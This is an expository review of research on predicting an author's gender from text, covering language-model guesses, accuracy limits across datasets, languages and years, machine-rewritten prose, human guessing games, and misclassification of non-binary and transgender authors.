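Most of the 18 models leaned toward "male", though Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones. Panda and colleagues suspect that training choices matter more than size.

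GPT-4.1 Mini's answers split 157 to 53, which shows that it used the topic and not only a fixed belief about who asks questions. A fixed belief alone would have produced the same answer every time. In their explanations, the models linked software, finance and a technical tone to men, and caregiving, teaching and travel planning to women. They usually gave a specific reason for "female", but often called "male" a neutral assumption or gave no reason for it.

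The prompt encouraged guessing because it listed "Male" and "Female" as the only options for gender and told the model to choose the best one. When Panda and colleagues instead told the models to avoid stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues, the guesses about gender almost disappeared. The study therefore shows what models assume about a user's gender when pushed to guess, not that they routinely form a view of it.

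Panda and colleagues found a hint that a model's guess about a user's gender can affect its ordinary answers. They had three models answer the questions again, sometimes with no gender given and sometimes for a user described as a man or a woman. Answers with no gender given were slightly closer in meaning to those for the gender the model had guessed than to those for the other gender. This result doesn't show whether chatbots respond differently to people who write in a gendered style.

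### Which limits a stronger model can remove

Published gender tests lag well behind the models people now use. Khan and colleagues' study dates from September 2026 but tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so its results may be a poor guide to current models. Newer models do much better on a related task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a document, and which of the two had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o got both answers right for 27 percent of the documents, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in late 2026, did so for 91 percent. Desai and colleagues did not ask about gender, so it is unknown how much newer models have improved at guessing it, if at all.

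Several of the failures described above came from the models rather than the texts. A model that can process longer inputs would not have failed on seven Reddit users. GPT-4o's loss of 13 points when it received a link instead of a username was also unrelated to how people write. A better model might avoid labelling every account as male, or treating an interest in programming as strong evidence of a male author.

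Other errors would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose women make up a share *p* of the people in some population who would write a particular text. The best guess is whichever gender is more common among them, and it is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. The highest accuracy a model can achieve from the text alone is the average of this probability over all the texts. For example, if the best guess is right 90 percent of the time for half the texts in a test and 55 percent of the time for the other half, no model can be expected to exceed 72.5 percent accuracy.

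Nobody knows this ceiling for tweets, speeches or Reddit comments. An existing model's accuracy shows only that the ceiling is probably at least that high, so a newer model might reach 75 percent on parliamentary speeches even if an existing one reached only 65. Longer texts usually raise the ceiling because they contain more clues. The ceiling for a single question about credit scores is presumably close to the baseline, so GPT-5's refusal to guess seems the most sensible response.

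A model can exceed the ceiling only by using information from outside the text, which current models sometimes have without browsing the web. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments newer than its training data and asked who had written each one. It named the correct account for 31 percent of all the comments, 69 percent of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2 percent of those by people with no earlier activity there.

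The model had presumably learned to recognize these people from their older posts. If it recognizes an author, it may also have learned the author's gender from something they wrote years ago. So even with every mention of gender removed, a test that uses public posts can measure the model's memory as well as its ability to infer gender from wording. The problem is likely to grow as models improve. When Desai and colleagues let Claude Fable 5.2 reason for longer, its success rate rose from 8 to 38 percent for accounts it had rated as only a little familiar.

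The Dutch boy whom most players took for a girl shows the difference between the two kinds of limit. If most people who write "lalaloveya <3" to their friends are girls, a perfect model given only his tweets would also guess "female". To guess correctly, it would need to recognize him or have information about him from outside the tweets.

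## Where accuracy falls: other texts, other languages, later years and machine-edited prose

Researchers usually test a classifier on authors from the same collection as its training data, who used the same site in the same years and were all labelled in the same way. People who use the classifier will probably apply it to different texts. A cross-dataset test, in which researchers train a classifier on one collection and test it on another, gives a better idea of how accurate it would be on those texts.

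### From conversations to blogs and back

Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, ran such tests on two collections that many earlier researchers had used. One contains everyday online conversations in English and Spanish from PAN's 2013 competition, and the other contains English blogs from 2004. The writers had stated their own gender, and there were equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

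The researchers joined each author's posts into one text and then trained several classifiers, some based on word frequencies and some on neural models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the accuracy of four of these classifiers in English.

| Classifier | Conversations, trained on conversations | Conversations, trained on blogs | Blogs, trained on blogs | Blogs, trained on conversations |
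|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive Bayes | 53% | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 60% | 51% | 76% | 57% |
| BERT | 61% | 53% | 76% | 65% |
| RoBERTa | 64% | 55% | 79% | 69% |

RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier throughout, but its accuracy fell by 9 or 10 points when it was trained on the other collection. The loss mattered more for conversations, where its accuracy fell from 64 percent, 14 points above chance, to only 5 points above chance after training on blogs. Chen and colleagues describe the accuracy of all their classifiers across collections as close to the baseline. That is fair for conversations and for the word-frequency methods, but RoBERTa's 69 percent on blogs after training on conversations is well above the baseline.

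Within a single collection, RoBERTa beat logistic regression by only 3 or 4 points in English. Chen and colleagues doubt that such a small gain justifies a model that is much harder to interpret. But when they trained on conversations and tested on blogs, the lead grew to 12 points. One likely reason is that RoBERTa, like word embeddings, can apply what it learns about a word in conversations to related words in blogs.

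RoBERTa trained on conversations was also more accurate on blogs (69 percent) than on new conversations (64 percent). Length cannot fully explain the difference, although the blogs in the test data averaged about 7,000 words per author and the conversations about 500. The standard version of RoBERTa processes only a few hundred words at a time, so it may have ignored most of each blog. RoBERTa's Spanish counterpart also classified 71 percent of the Spanish conversations correctly, though they averaged only about 230 words per author. Some kinds of text seem to contain more clues to gender than others, regardless of what the classifier was trained on.

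### Markers that disappear and markers that reverse

To find out why accuracy fell, Chen and colleagues measured 46 features of style, including word length, parts of speech, readability and emotion words, in the two English collections. They estimated how well each feature predicted gender among authors of similar age. Many features were significant in only one collection. Readability scores and syllables per word were related to gender only in blogs, and adjectives only in conversations. Of the grammatical features, only auxiliary verbs (such as "have" and "will") and named entities were significant in both.

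This comparison probably makes the two collections look more different than they are. The training data had about 76,000 authors for the English conversations and only about 4,200 for the blogs, so a small difference between men and women could be statistically significant in the first group and go undetected in the second. A change of direction is better evidence that collections differ, as with adjectives, which women used more than men in the English conversations but less in the Spanish ones.

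A simplified calculation shows how much such changes matter. Suppose a classifier relies equally on many independent gender markers, which together separate women's and men's average scores by *D* standard deviations. Its accuracy is then Φ(*D*/2). In a new collection, a share *s* of the markers work as before, a share *r* work equally well in the opposite direction, and the rest no longer differ by gender. The separation becomes

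(*s* − *r*)*D*

A classifier with 79 percent accuracy has a *D* of about 1.61. Its accuracy falls to 69 percent if 60 percent of its markers still work and the rest no longer differ between women and men, or if 80 percent still work and 20 percent reverse. A marker that reverses therefore lowers *D* twice as much as one that disappears. If as many markers reverse as still work, the classifier does no better than chance, even though women and men may write as differently in the new collection as in the old one.

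Chen and colleagues also examined which conversations RoBERTa got wrong. They used a program to sort the English conversations by topic and found that women and men of the same age had largely the same favorite topics, with websites and marketing first for everyone. But when one gender wrote about a topic more often, the classifier tended to misclassify the other gender's conversations about it. It was more likely to mistake men for women when they wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture, and women for men when they wrote about games. A classifier could make the same errors in any new collection where more men discuss furniture or more women discuss games.

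### Tweets, diaries and newspapers

Several competitions have tested whether programs can predict gender in a genre they were not trained on. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, describe one in which 22 teams trained their programs on tweets without knowing what the test texts would be. The table shows the best accuracy on each set of test texts and the scores of the team that did best on English blogs.

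| Test texts | Authors | Best team | Team that did best on English blogs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English blogs | 78 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Spanish blogs | 56 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| English social media | 348 | 55.8% | 50.3% |
| Spanish social media | 64 | 70.3% | 64.1% |
| Dutch reviews | 500 | 61.8% | 50.4% |

The best team's 75.6 percent on English blogs is weak evidence that a classifier trained on tweets works well on other kinds of text. The test included only 78 bloggers, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 84 percent, and the top score among many teams is usually partly luck. The average on these blogs was about 61 percent. On the larger sets of English social media posts and Dutch reviews, the same team did no better than a coin toss.

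But the low scores on English social media are weak evidence against training on tweets. PAN used the same test posts in 2014, when teams could train on similar posts, and the best score was only 54.2 percent. The posts came from the 2013 collection that Chen and colleagues later used, on which even RoBERTa reached only 64 percent. A low score in a cross-dataset test can mean that the classifier learned the wrong things or that the test texts contain few clues to the author's gender. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by also training a classifier on texts like those in the test.

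Two later competitions made that comparison. *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Cross-Genre Gender Prediction (GxG) Task* (Dell'Orletta and Nissim, 2018) reports results for five genres of Italian text. Each program predicted authors' gender in a genre twice, once after training on that genre and once after training only on the others. *Overview of the Cross-Genre Gender Prediction Shared Task on Dutch at CLIN29* (Haagsma, Kreutz and colleagues, 2019) reports the same comparison for three genres. The table gives the average accuracy of all the programs, and chance is 50 percent.

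| Tested on | Italian, same genre | Italian, other genres | Dutch, same genre | Dutch, other genres |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tweets | 55.2% | 55.0% | 61.4% | 54.3% |
| YouTube comments | 53.2% | 50.5% | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Newspaper articles | 51.8% | 48.8% | 60.1% | 53.2% |
| Children's essays | 58.0% | 55.5% | | |
| Diaries | 61.0% | 57.0% | | |
| Average | 55.8% | 53.4% | 60.6% | 53.7% |

The Dutch programs lost about two-thirds of their advantage over chance when they were trained on other genres. The Italian programs lost less, but their advantage was smaller to begin with. No Italian program reached 70 percent accuracy in any genre, although the best program in PAN's 2015 competition had scored 86 percent on Italian Twitter users. The 2015 programs had many tweets by each person, while the Italian programs in 2018 classified one tweet at a time. Dell'Orletta and Nissim also suspect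 that the 86 percent came partly from programs identifying individual authors.

In the Italian tests, half the authors in each genre were women. Yet the programs trained on other genres guessed that women had written nearly all the newspaper articles, and most of them guessed that men had written nearly all the YouTube comments. When the programs trained on the genre they were tested on, their guesses were much more balanced.

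The earlier invented scores show how this can happen. Women averaged 52, men averaged 48, and the rule was to guess "woman" above 50. Suppose something about newspaper prose, such as longer sentences, adds 20 points to everyone's score. Women now average 72 and men 68, so the rule labels 99 percent of the women and 96 percent of the men as women, and its accuracy drops from 58 to 51 percent. The gap between women and men has not changed, so moving the cutoff to 70 would restore the original accuracy. But high scores could also mean that most of the journalists were women, so a researcher would need to know roughly how many were women to be sure that 70 was the right cutoff.

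This kind of failure also makes estimates for whole groups less reliable. Those estimates are accurate only if most mistakes cancel out, which doesn't happen when a change of genre pushes nearly every guess in the same direction. Someone who used these programs to count women in Italian journalism would wrongly conclude that almost all the journalists were women.

### From one language to another

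A classifier that depends on words should do badly on users who write in a language it wasn't trained on, because most words in one language mean nothing in another. Ljubešić, Fišer and Erjavec (2017), in *Language-independent Gender Prediction on Twitter*, tested this with TwiSty, a collection of Twitter users who wrote in German, Italian, Dutch, French, Portuguese or Spanish. Annotators had inferred each user's gender from the name, bio and profile picture. The researchers downloaded 45 million tweets by 16,156 of these users.

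They trained two kinds of classifier. The first used every sequence of five characters in a person's tweets, which captures words and parts of words. The second used 51 features that exist in any language, such as the share of tweets with an emoji or a link, the usual time of posting, the number of followers and the color of the profile's background. Many of these features describe the account rather than its text, so the second classifier's results do not measure how accurately gender can be predicted from text alone.

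The table shows F1 scores, averaged over women and men in proportion to their numbers. Always guessing the larger group would score between 35 and 51 on this measure, depending on the language. The figures for "other languages" are averages over five classifiers, each trained on one of the remaining languages.

| Tested on | Character sequences, same language | Character sequences, other languages | General features, same language | General features, other languages |
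|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German | 77.9 | 61.3 | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Italian | 62.5 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| Dutch | 80.7 | 61.6 | 68.0 | 61.1 |
| French | 78.7 | 56.6 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Portuguese | 85.3 | 53.2 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| Spanish | 83.0 | 58.0 | 71.5 | 63.5 |

Within a language, character sequences predicted gender better than the general features did, except in Italian, which had only 429 users to train on. Across languages, character sequences lost up to 32 points of accuracy, and the general features did better for every language except Dutch. Character sequences probably still worked to some extent because languages share emojis, links, punctuation and hashtags, and because related languages share parts of words.

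In all six languages, women used emojis in a larger share of their tweets, and men posted more links. Other differences depended on the language. Retweets made up a larger share of men's tweets than of women's in Dutch, but a smaller share in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The volunteers in TwiSty had all posted the results of a personality test, and Ljubešić and colleagues caution that this group may not be typical of Twitter users.

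Another approach, called bleaching, replaces words with more abstract features, such as their length and how common they are. In *Bleaching Text*, van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers trained on bleached text transferred to other languages better than classifiers trained on words. People who guessed the gender of authors writing in another language did about as well as the bleached classifiers. However, bleaching did not bring the expected benefit when one of the Italian teams used it to move between genres.

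### When grammar states the writer's gender

In some languages, unlike English, writers often have to indicate their own gender. A woman who writes "I'm tired" in Spanish would normally put "estoy cansada", and a man "estoy cansado". In Portuguese, women traditionally say "obrigada" for "thank you" and men "obrigado". Russian and Slovene mark gender on past-tense verbs, so even "I went" can reveal the writer's gender.

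These endings indicate gender more directly than the markers described so far. Women use emojis more on average, but plenty of men use them too. A woman who writes "estoy cansada" has come close to stating her gender, whatever her topic or style, much as if she had written "as a mother" in an English tweet. High accuracy in these languages therefore doesn't show that women and men have very different styles, and a classifier that relies on the endings has nothing to use in English.

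Gendered word endings don't always match the author's gender, because people quote others and post song lyrics. Nonbinary people may avoid these endings, alternate between them or use newer forms such as the Spanish "-e", and a program with only two labels will misclassify them in every case.

The TwiSty results do not show how much grammatical gender helps the classifier. Portuguese and Spanish, which mark the speaker's gender on many adjectives, had the highest scores for character sequences, but they also had by far the most users. Italian marks gender this way too, but had the lowest score. German and Dutch do not mark it in sentences like "I'm tired", yet both scored close to French, which does. To measure style alone, a researcher would have to remove the gendered endings and retrain the classifier.

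### As Twitter's language changes

Even within one site and language, a classifier's markers can go out of date. Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar found in 2018 that models for profiling Twitter users became less accurate as the language of the site changed. This may be one reason an earlier year's tweets did not help Basile and colleagues.

The link between emoticons and gender may have changed over time. Emoticons were more common among women in the American tweets that Bamman and colleagues collected in 2011. In TwiSty, assembled several years later, men used emoticons such as :) in a larger share of their tweets in all six languages, while women used more emojis. Perhaps women switched to emojis sooner. The two collections also differ in country and language, so time may not be the reason. Whatever the reason, :) would have been a misleading cue in TwiSty for a classifier trained on the 2011 tweets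 to associate it with women.

*TimeLMs* (2022) measured change on Twitter more directly, though it didn't test gender. The researchers trained language models on tweets up to a given date, then checked how well the models predicted the words of later tweets. A model trained on tweets up to early 2020 did 13.68 percent worse on tweets from the last three months of 2021 than on tweets from the end of its training period. The pandemic brought many new words and subjects in those years, so the change may have been unusually fast. The figure also doesn't show how much less accurate gender prediction would become, because much of the new vocabulary could be equally common among women and men.

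Running a classifier from 2011 or 2017 on recent tweets by people who have stated their gender would test whether its accuracy has fallen. This became much harder in 2023, when Twitter ended free access to the interface researchers used to download posts. Collecting a new sample large enough to measure a change of a few percentage points now requires paying for access or finding another way to collect posts.

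Old results have also become harder to check. Because of Twitter's terms, researchers had shared lists of accounts and tweets rather than the texts, so anyone repeating a study had to download the posts again. TwiSty consists of such lists, and PAN's 2016 competition gave teams the web addresses of tweets. Without the interface, a list is of little use to anyone who did not keep a copy of the tweets.

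Even when downloading was free, labelled datasets shrank over time. PAN, for instance, built its 2016 training data from its 2014 collection and had to drop everyone whose account was no longer public. If the people who leave write differently from those who stay, a classifier's accuracy on the remaining accounts can change even if everyone's writing stays the same.

### Text that a language model has rewritten

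Many people now ask a language model to polish their writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues tested how this affects the clues a text gives about its author. For gender, they used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, half of them women, with up to 4,000 words from each. They trained classifiers on the original speeches, had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite the texts, and ran the same classifiers on the rewrites. The models were given neutral instructions, such as to rephrase a text or correct its grammar, and none mentioned gender.

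The average F1 score for gender was 0.694 on the original speeches and 0.623 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.495 for random guessing. Rewriting removed a little over a third of the classifiers' advantage over chance. It changed the meaning of the study's texts only slightly, according to a program that compares the content of two passages.

Sourati and colleagues also found that, among speeches a classifier had originally labelled correctly, rewriting changed the guess from "female" to "male" more often than the reverse. They call this effect small (*d* = 0.37, 95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). Rewriting shifted guesses about age and political party much more, toward older authors (*d* = 1.09) and Democrats (*d* = 1.35).

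Unlike the earlier *d* values, which compared women with men, this one measures how consistently the guesses shifted toward "male" across the classifiers' many training runs, each on different parts of the data. It doesn't give the share of women whom a classifier would newly mistake for men.

Changes in particular words explain some of the loss. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men (*d* = 0.25), but after rewriting the gap was 0.09 and no longer significant. The gap in social words, which women also used more, shrank less, from 0.36 to 0.28. Across the study's texts, which also included essays and Facebook posts, the language models cut pronouns, swear words and conversational words like "yeah" and "um". On Twitter, pronouns were mostly markers of female authors and swear words mostly of male authors, so the same edits could make some tweets look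 more male and others more female.

Some of the lost accuracy might also be recoverable. The classifiers were trained only on unedited speeches, so the rewritten ones were in effect a new genre. A classifier trained on rewritten speeches might detect gender differences that these missed, or correct the lean toward "male" by moving its cutoff. The study did not test this, so it is unclear how much information about gender the rewriting removed and how much it only altered.

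GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may preserve a writer's style better or change it more. Congressional speeches are also longer and more formal than tweets. An informal tweet has more slang, emojis and odd spellings for a model to remove, so the effect could well be larger on Twitter, but few people may use a model to edit a tweet. Machine editing is spreading elsewhere. Sourati and colleagues found that stories on Reddit, local news articles and computer-science abstracts all became more uniform in complexity after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, although other changes in those years may have contributed.

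Machine translation raised a similar problem before chatbots were common. In 2020, Hovy and colleagues reported that it made authors seem older and more male than they did in their original language. Grammar is one way this can happen. A system that translates "I'm tired" into Spanish has to choose between the feminine "cansada" and the masculine "cansado". If it chooses the masculine form by default, a woman's tweet will read as if a man wrote it. A program that then guesses "man" has interpreted the Spanish correctly, and the error comes from the translation.

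## People whose tweets do not fit the pattern

Classifiers misidentify the gender of some authors even when the test texts closely resemble the training texts. Studies that compare several guesses about the same authors suggest that many of these errors recur for the same people rather than occurring at random, so a second reader or another program may not correct them.

### A game with 200 Twitter users

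The Dutch boy whom most players took for a girl was one of 200 users in the guessing game that Nguyen and colleagues ran in 2013. The researchers had picked the users at random from a larger labelled collection. The group included 102 women and girls and 98 men and boys, and 121 were under 20. For each user, players read 20 to 40 tweets, with names changed and links removed, then guessed the user's gender and age. Everyone who judged a given user read the same tweets. After each guess, the game showed the correct answer, a program's guess and other players' guesses.

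Players made 46,903 guesses in about three months. The researchers removed guesses that did not seem genuine and most repeat visits, which left 41,989, or about 210 per Twitter user. Players who made at least seven guesses were right about gender 71 percent of the time on average. A logistic regression program that used single words was right for 69 percent of the users. The majority vote of all players was right for 84 percent and wrong for 16 men and 16 women.

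If each guess independently had a 71 percent chance of being right, the majority of 210 players would almost never be wrong. Voting removes errors that differ from player to player, but not errors that most players make about the same user. The majority was wrong about 32 users, so many of the players' errors must have been shared.

The program's errors also overlapped with the players'. These counts follow from the published results:

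| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority of players right | 127 | 41 | 168 |
| Majority of players wrong | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

The program and the players were both wrong about 21 users, or 10.5 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 10. The program misclassified two-thirds of the users whom the players misjudged, but only a quarter of the rest.

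A few of the 21 people may have been labelled with the wrong gender, which would make correct guesses by the players and the program look like shared errors. The annotators used Facebook and LinkedIn profiles as well as Twitter, so such mistakes were probably uncommon.

### Near-unanimous and evenly split guesses

The players' guesses ranged from almost unanimous to evenly divided. One 15-year-old girl wrote about spending time with her girlfriends and used hearts and stretched words, and 96 percent of 220 players guessed that she was female. A 40-year-old woman joked about falling over and about the Dutch cabinet's troubles, and only 46 percent of 200 players guessed correctly. Her tweets gave players few clues to her gender, rather than resembling a stereotypical man's. Similarly, in *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020), three volunteers judged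 300 single product reviews and could not agree on the author's gender for 55 of them.

Nguyen and colleagues measured disagreement about each user with entropy. If a share *p* of players guess "male", the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of players' guesses about a user's gender is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the guesses are evenly split. It was about 0.24 for a 15-year-old girl and above 0.99 for a 40-year-old woman. Players also took longer over the users they disagreed about (a correlation of 0.41).

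Among women, entropy rose with age (a correlation of 0.27), but the researchers reported no such trend for men or for all users together. They suggest that older women emphasize aspects of themselves other than gender in their tweets. Players may also have had clearer expectations of teenage girls than of middle-aged women. The correlation is modest, accounting for about 7 percent of the variation, and only 17 of the women were 40 or older. Because entropy measures disagreement among players, this result does not show that they were wrong more often about older women.

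The more strongly the program rated a user as male, the more players tended to guess "male" (a rank correlation of 0.58), even though its training data labelled users only as male or female. Users whom players found ambiguous therefore tended to get less extreme scores.

### Whether the game reveals a ceiling

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that between 10.5 and 16 percent of Dutch Twitter users do not write in the way the crowd associates with their sex. They asked whether a program with only the text could be expected to do much better than the crowd, but acknowledged that the crowd's accuracy is not necessarily an upper limit.

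As with the language models discussed earlier, the 84 percent means only that the ceiling is probably at least that high. With only 200 users, the figure could also be off by five or six points.

The result also describes the selected tweets more than the people who wrote them. If the 20 to 40 tweets chosen for a user were untypical, they would have misled all 210 players. More players would not have helped, but more tweets might have. Van der Goot and colleagues tested this with another 200 Dutch users, half of them women. Readers who saw 20 tweets per user were right 70.5 percent of the time on average, and a program based on words and character sequences was right 69.0 percent of the time from the same tweets. When the program had 200 tweets from each of these users, its accuracy rose to 81.0 percent. It had been trained on 200 tweets per user, which put it at a disadvantage with 20, but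 training it on 20 improved the results only slightly.

The game was part of a website where visitors could enter a Twitter account and have a program guess the owner's gender from the latest 200 tweets. *TweetGenie* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and Meder, 2014) reports that the program was right for 94 percent of 135 users who had sent reliable feedback, but for only 82 percent of 50 users chosen at random from the accounts visitors had entered. The users with feedback were older and more often male, so the higher figure may not apply to others. The lower figure is based on so few users that the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 90 percent, which is too wide a range to tell whether 200 tweets are enough for the program to guess more accurately than the crowd.

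Combining readers' guesses with a program's can be more accurate than using either alone. In the game, at least one of the two was right about 179 of the 200 users, or 89.5 percent. Reaching that figure would require knowing which to trust for each user, but part of the gain is possible in practice. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, asked paid American readers to judge 2,607 Twitter users, with nine readers for each. The majority vote was right for 85.8 percent of the users and a program for 82.9 percent. A simple combination of the program's guess and the share of readers who had guessed "female" was right for 87.7 percent, so the crowd alone had not reached the highest accuracy possible.

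The game therefore supports a limit on predicting gender for readers who share the same expectations and see a few dozen tweets, but it does not establish one for programs that have more text or use subtler features. Bamman and colleagues reached 88 percent accuracy with several hundred tweets per author, though their users and labels differed from the game's.

The American results confirm that errors are not random. Based on the published figures, the readers and the program were both wrong about roughly 9 percent of the users, compared with about 2.4 percent if their errors had been unrelated. The estimate is approximate because the published tables do not quite agree.

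### What readers expect of women and men

Readers in the American study were mostly right about which words women and men used more. They associated words about beauty, friends, housework and feelings with women, and words about sport, politics, business and technology with men, which matched the data. Individual readers guessed the author's gender correctly 75.7 percent of the time. They were most confident when a tweet mentioned a family role such as "husband", and least confident about formal vocabulary.

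Readers more often misjudged the gender of men, while the program more often misclassified women. The readers' majority guess was wrong for about 16 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women. The program was wrong for 15 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. An author's chance of being misclassified therefore depends on who or what is guessing as well as on how the author writes.

A program trained on readers' guesses can also learn their errors. Flekova and colleagues trained one classifier on users' self-reported gender and another on the gender most readers guessed, then tested both on 11,196 other users. The first classified 85.3 percent of users correctly and the second 83.4 percent. The second did worse mostly because it recognized only 79 percent of the men, compared with about 85 percent for the first.

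Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2016), in *Real Men Don’t Say “Cute”*, looked for words that had misled readers, using what appear to be the same ratings. Readers were more likely to mistake a man for a woman if he wrote "cute", "love" or "wonderful", and a woman for a man if she wrote about news or technology. The table compares how strongly some of these words correlated with readers' guesses and with the authors' actual gender.

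| Word | Readers associated it with | Correlation with guesses | Correlation with actual gender |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| "love" | women | 0.335 | 0.252 |
| "cute" | women | 0.239 | 0.204 |
| "you" | women | 0.193 | 0.127 |
| "sports" | men | 0.154 | 0.086 |
| "war" | men | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| "Ebola" | men | 0.081 | 0.006 |
| "research" | men | 0.055 | −0.005 |

Both studies conclude that readers exaggerate basically accurate stereotypes, but the larger correlations in the third column are not enough to prove this on their own. Readers guess from the text alone, and an author's gender is only loosely related to it. Any genuine gender marker will therefore correlate more strongly with good guesses than with gender, even if the reader weights every word correctly. Such a reader would also sometimes mistake a man who wrote "cute" for a woman.

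If readers estimated probabilities ideally, a word's correlation with guessed gender would exceed its correlation with actual gender by the same factor for every word. The factor is about 1.2 for "cute", 1.3 for "love" and 1.8 for "sports", which suggests that readers relied too much on "sports" relative to the other two. Readers were most clearly mistaken about "Ebola" and "research". Carpenter and colleagues describe the belief that men write "research" more often as correct, but their figures show almost no difference between women and men. These correlations are small, and those for single words are imprecise.

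Readers still use similar cues. In the October 2026 experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, people rated a language model as more masculine when it talked about sports than when it talked about relationships, at least when it was told to seem masculine. When it was told to seem neither masculine nor feminine, its average rating was 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint. One participant treated football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she, a woman, had watched a game the day before. Because the text had no human author, the experiment can't show how often readers' expectations are wrong.

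### Non-binary authors

A classifier that labels every author as either a woman or a man is wrong about every non-binary author, however much text it has. This barely affects its reported accuracy, because the group is small. In the sample that Fadaei and colleagues recruited to match the US adult population in sex, age and ethnicity, 19 of 1,060 people, or 1.8 percent, described themselves as non-binary, genderfluid or agender. If a classifier were right about 80 percent of the women and men in such a sample, including the non-binary people would lower its accuracy only to about 78.6 percent.

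A score near the middle does not identify a non-binary author either. Players of the Dutch game were almost evenly divided over the gender of the 40-year-old woman. Non-binary people's writing need not fall between women's and men's. *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2023) covers 3.9 million tweets by 4,051 users, grouped by the pronouns in their profiles. Users with "she" pronouns and users with "he" pronouns each had profanity in 17.1 percent of their tweets. In the six groups with other pronouns or combinations, such as "she/they" and "they/xe", the figure was between 13.9 and 15.4 percent. Swearing would therefore not help a classifier that only compared women with men, even though the other groups swore less on average. Some of the "she/they" users were probably women, though.

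In *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023) tested how existing gender-prediction tools classify non-binary authors. They collected about a million posts by 1,670 Tumblr bloggers whose profiles indicated a non-binary gender, and 180,000 comments by about 44,000 Reddit users. They labelled most of the Reddit users by the forum they had commented in, which is less reliable than using profiles because anyone can comment in a forum meant for non-binary people.

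One commercial tool, uClassify, labelled more than 91 percent of the non-binary authors' texts as female. Jaiswal and colleagues see this as reinforcing a belief that non-binary people are effeminate. But uClassify labelled almost all texts as female, including 87 percent of men's Reddit comments and 95 percent of women's, so we can learn little from its results about how non-binary people write. A second tool, Readable, also used the label "female" most often, though it labelled about one text in six as neutral. The third, Gender Guesser, leaned slightly toward "male" on Reddit and "female" on Tumblr.

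The researchers then trained BERT to label each text's author as a woman, a man or non-binary. They used the same proportions of texts from each group for both sites, so always guessing one of the larger groups would be right about 36 percent of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | All texts correct | Non-binary authors' texts correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reddit | Reddit | 84% | 93% |
| Tumblr | Tumblr | 67% | 66% |
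| Reddit | Tumblr | 37% | 33% |
| Tumblr | Reddit | 38% | 75% |
| Tumblr, plus 5,000 Reddit comments per gender | Reddit | 77% | 90% |

The high scores on Reddit probably depend heavily on topic. One comment that BERT classified correctly was about which pronouns people are allowed to use. A program that recognizes discussions of non-binary identity will do well in forums devoted to it, but may miss a non-binary person who tweets about football. Jaiswal and colleagues also describe splitting the data by comment rather than by author, so one person's comments could appear in both the training and test data. Since the average non-binary blogger had written about 600 posts, the program may have recognized some individuals. When the researchers tested it on the other site, its overall accuracy was barely above the baseline.

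ChatGPT, given no training examples, showed a similar contrast. It correctly classified 76 percent of 1,500 Reddit comments but only 40 percent of 1,500 Tumblr posts, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Adding a "non-binary" label causes the same problem as identifying women in mostly male groups, because the group is small. Suppose a program recognizes 90 percent of non-binary authors but also gives that label to 5 percent of women and men. Among 1,000 authors, 18 of them non-binary, it would correctly label about 16 non-binary authors and mislabel about 49 women and men, so about three out of four "non-binary" guesses would be wrong.

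### Transgender authors

A classifier that chooses between "man" and "woman" can be right about a trans woman or a trans man, but a test will count the guess as correct only if the gender label matches the person's identity. If a dataset lists a trans woman as a man because of an old first name, a guess of "woman" will count as an error. If her tweets are in the training data, the classifier will treat her words as evidence that an author is a man.

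Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024), in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, built a collection of YouTube transcripts that separates these groups. They took the speakers' genders from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, so the labels are not necessarily self-reported. Four people had two genders listed, and the researchers kept the more recent. The collection contains 13 trans women, 6 trans men, 15 non-binary people, 55 cisgender women and 79 cisgender men (cisgender people identify with the sex they were assigned at birth).

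The researchers cut the transcripts into short segments, took the same number from each group and trained classifiers to choose among the five labels. The best classifiers had F1 scores of nearly 0.8 for four of the five groups, compared with 0.2 for random guessing. Cisgender women and non-binary people were the hardest to identify.

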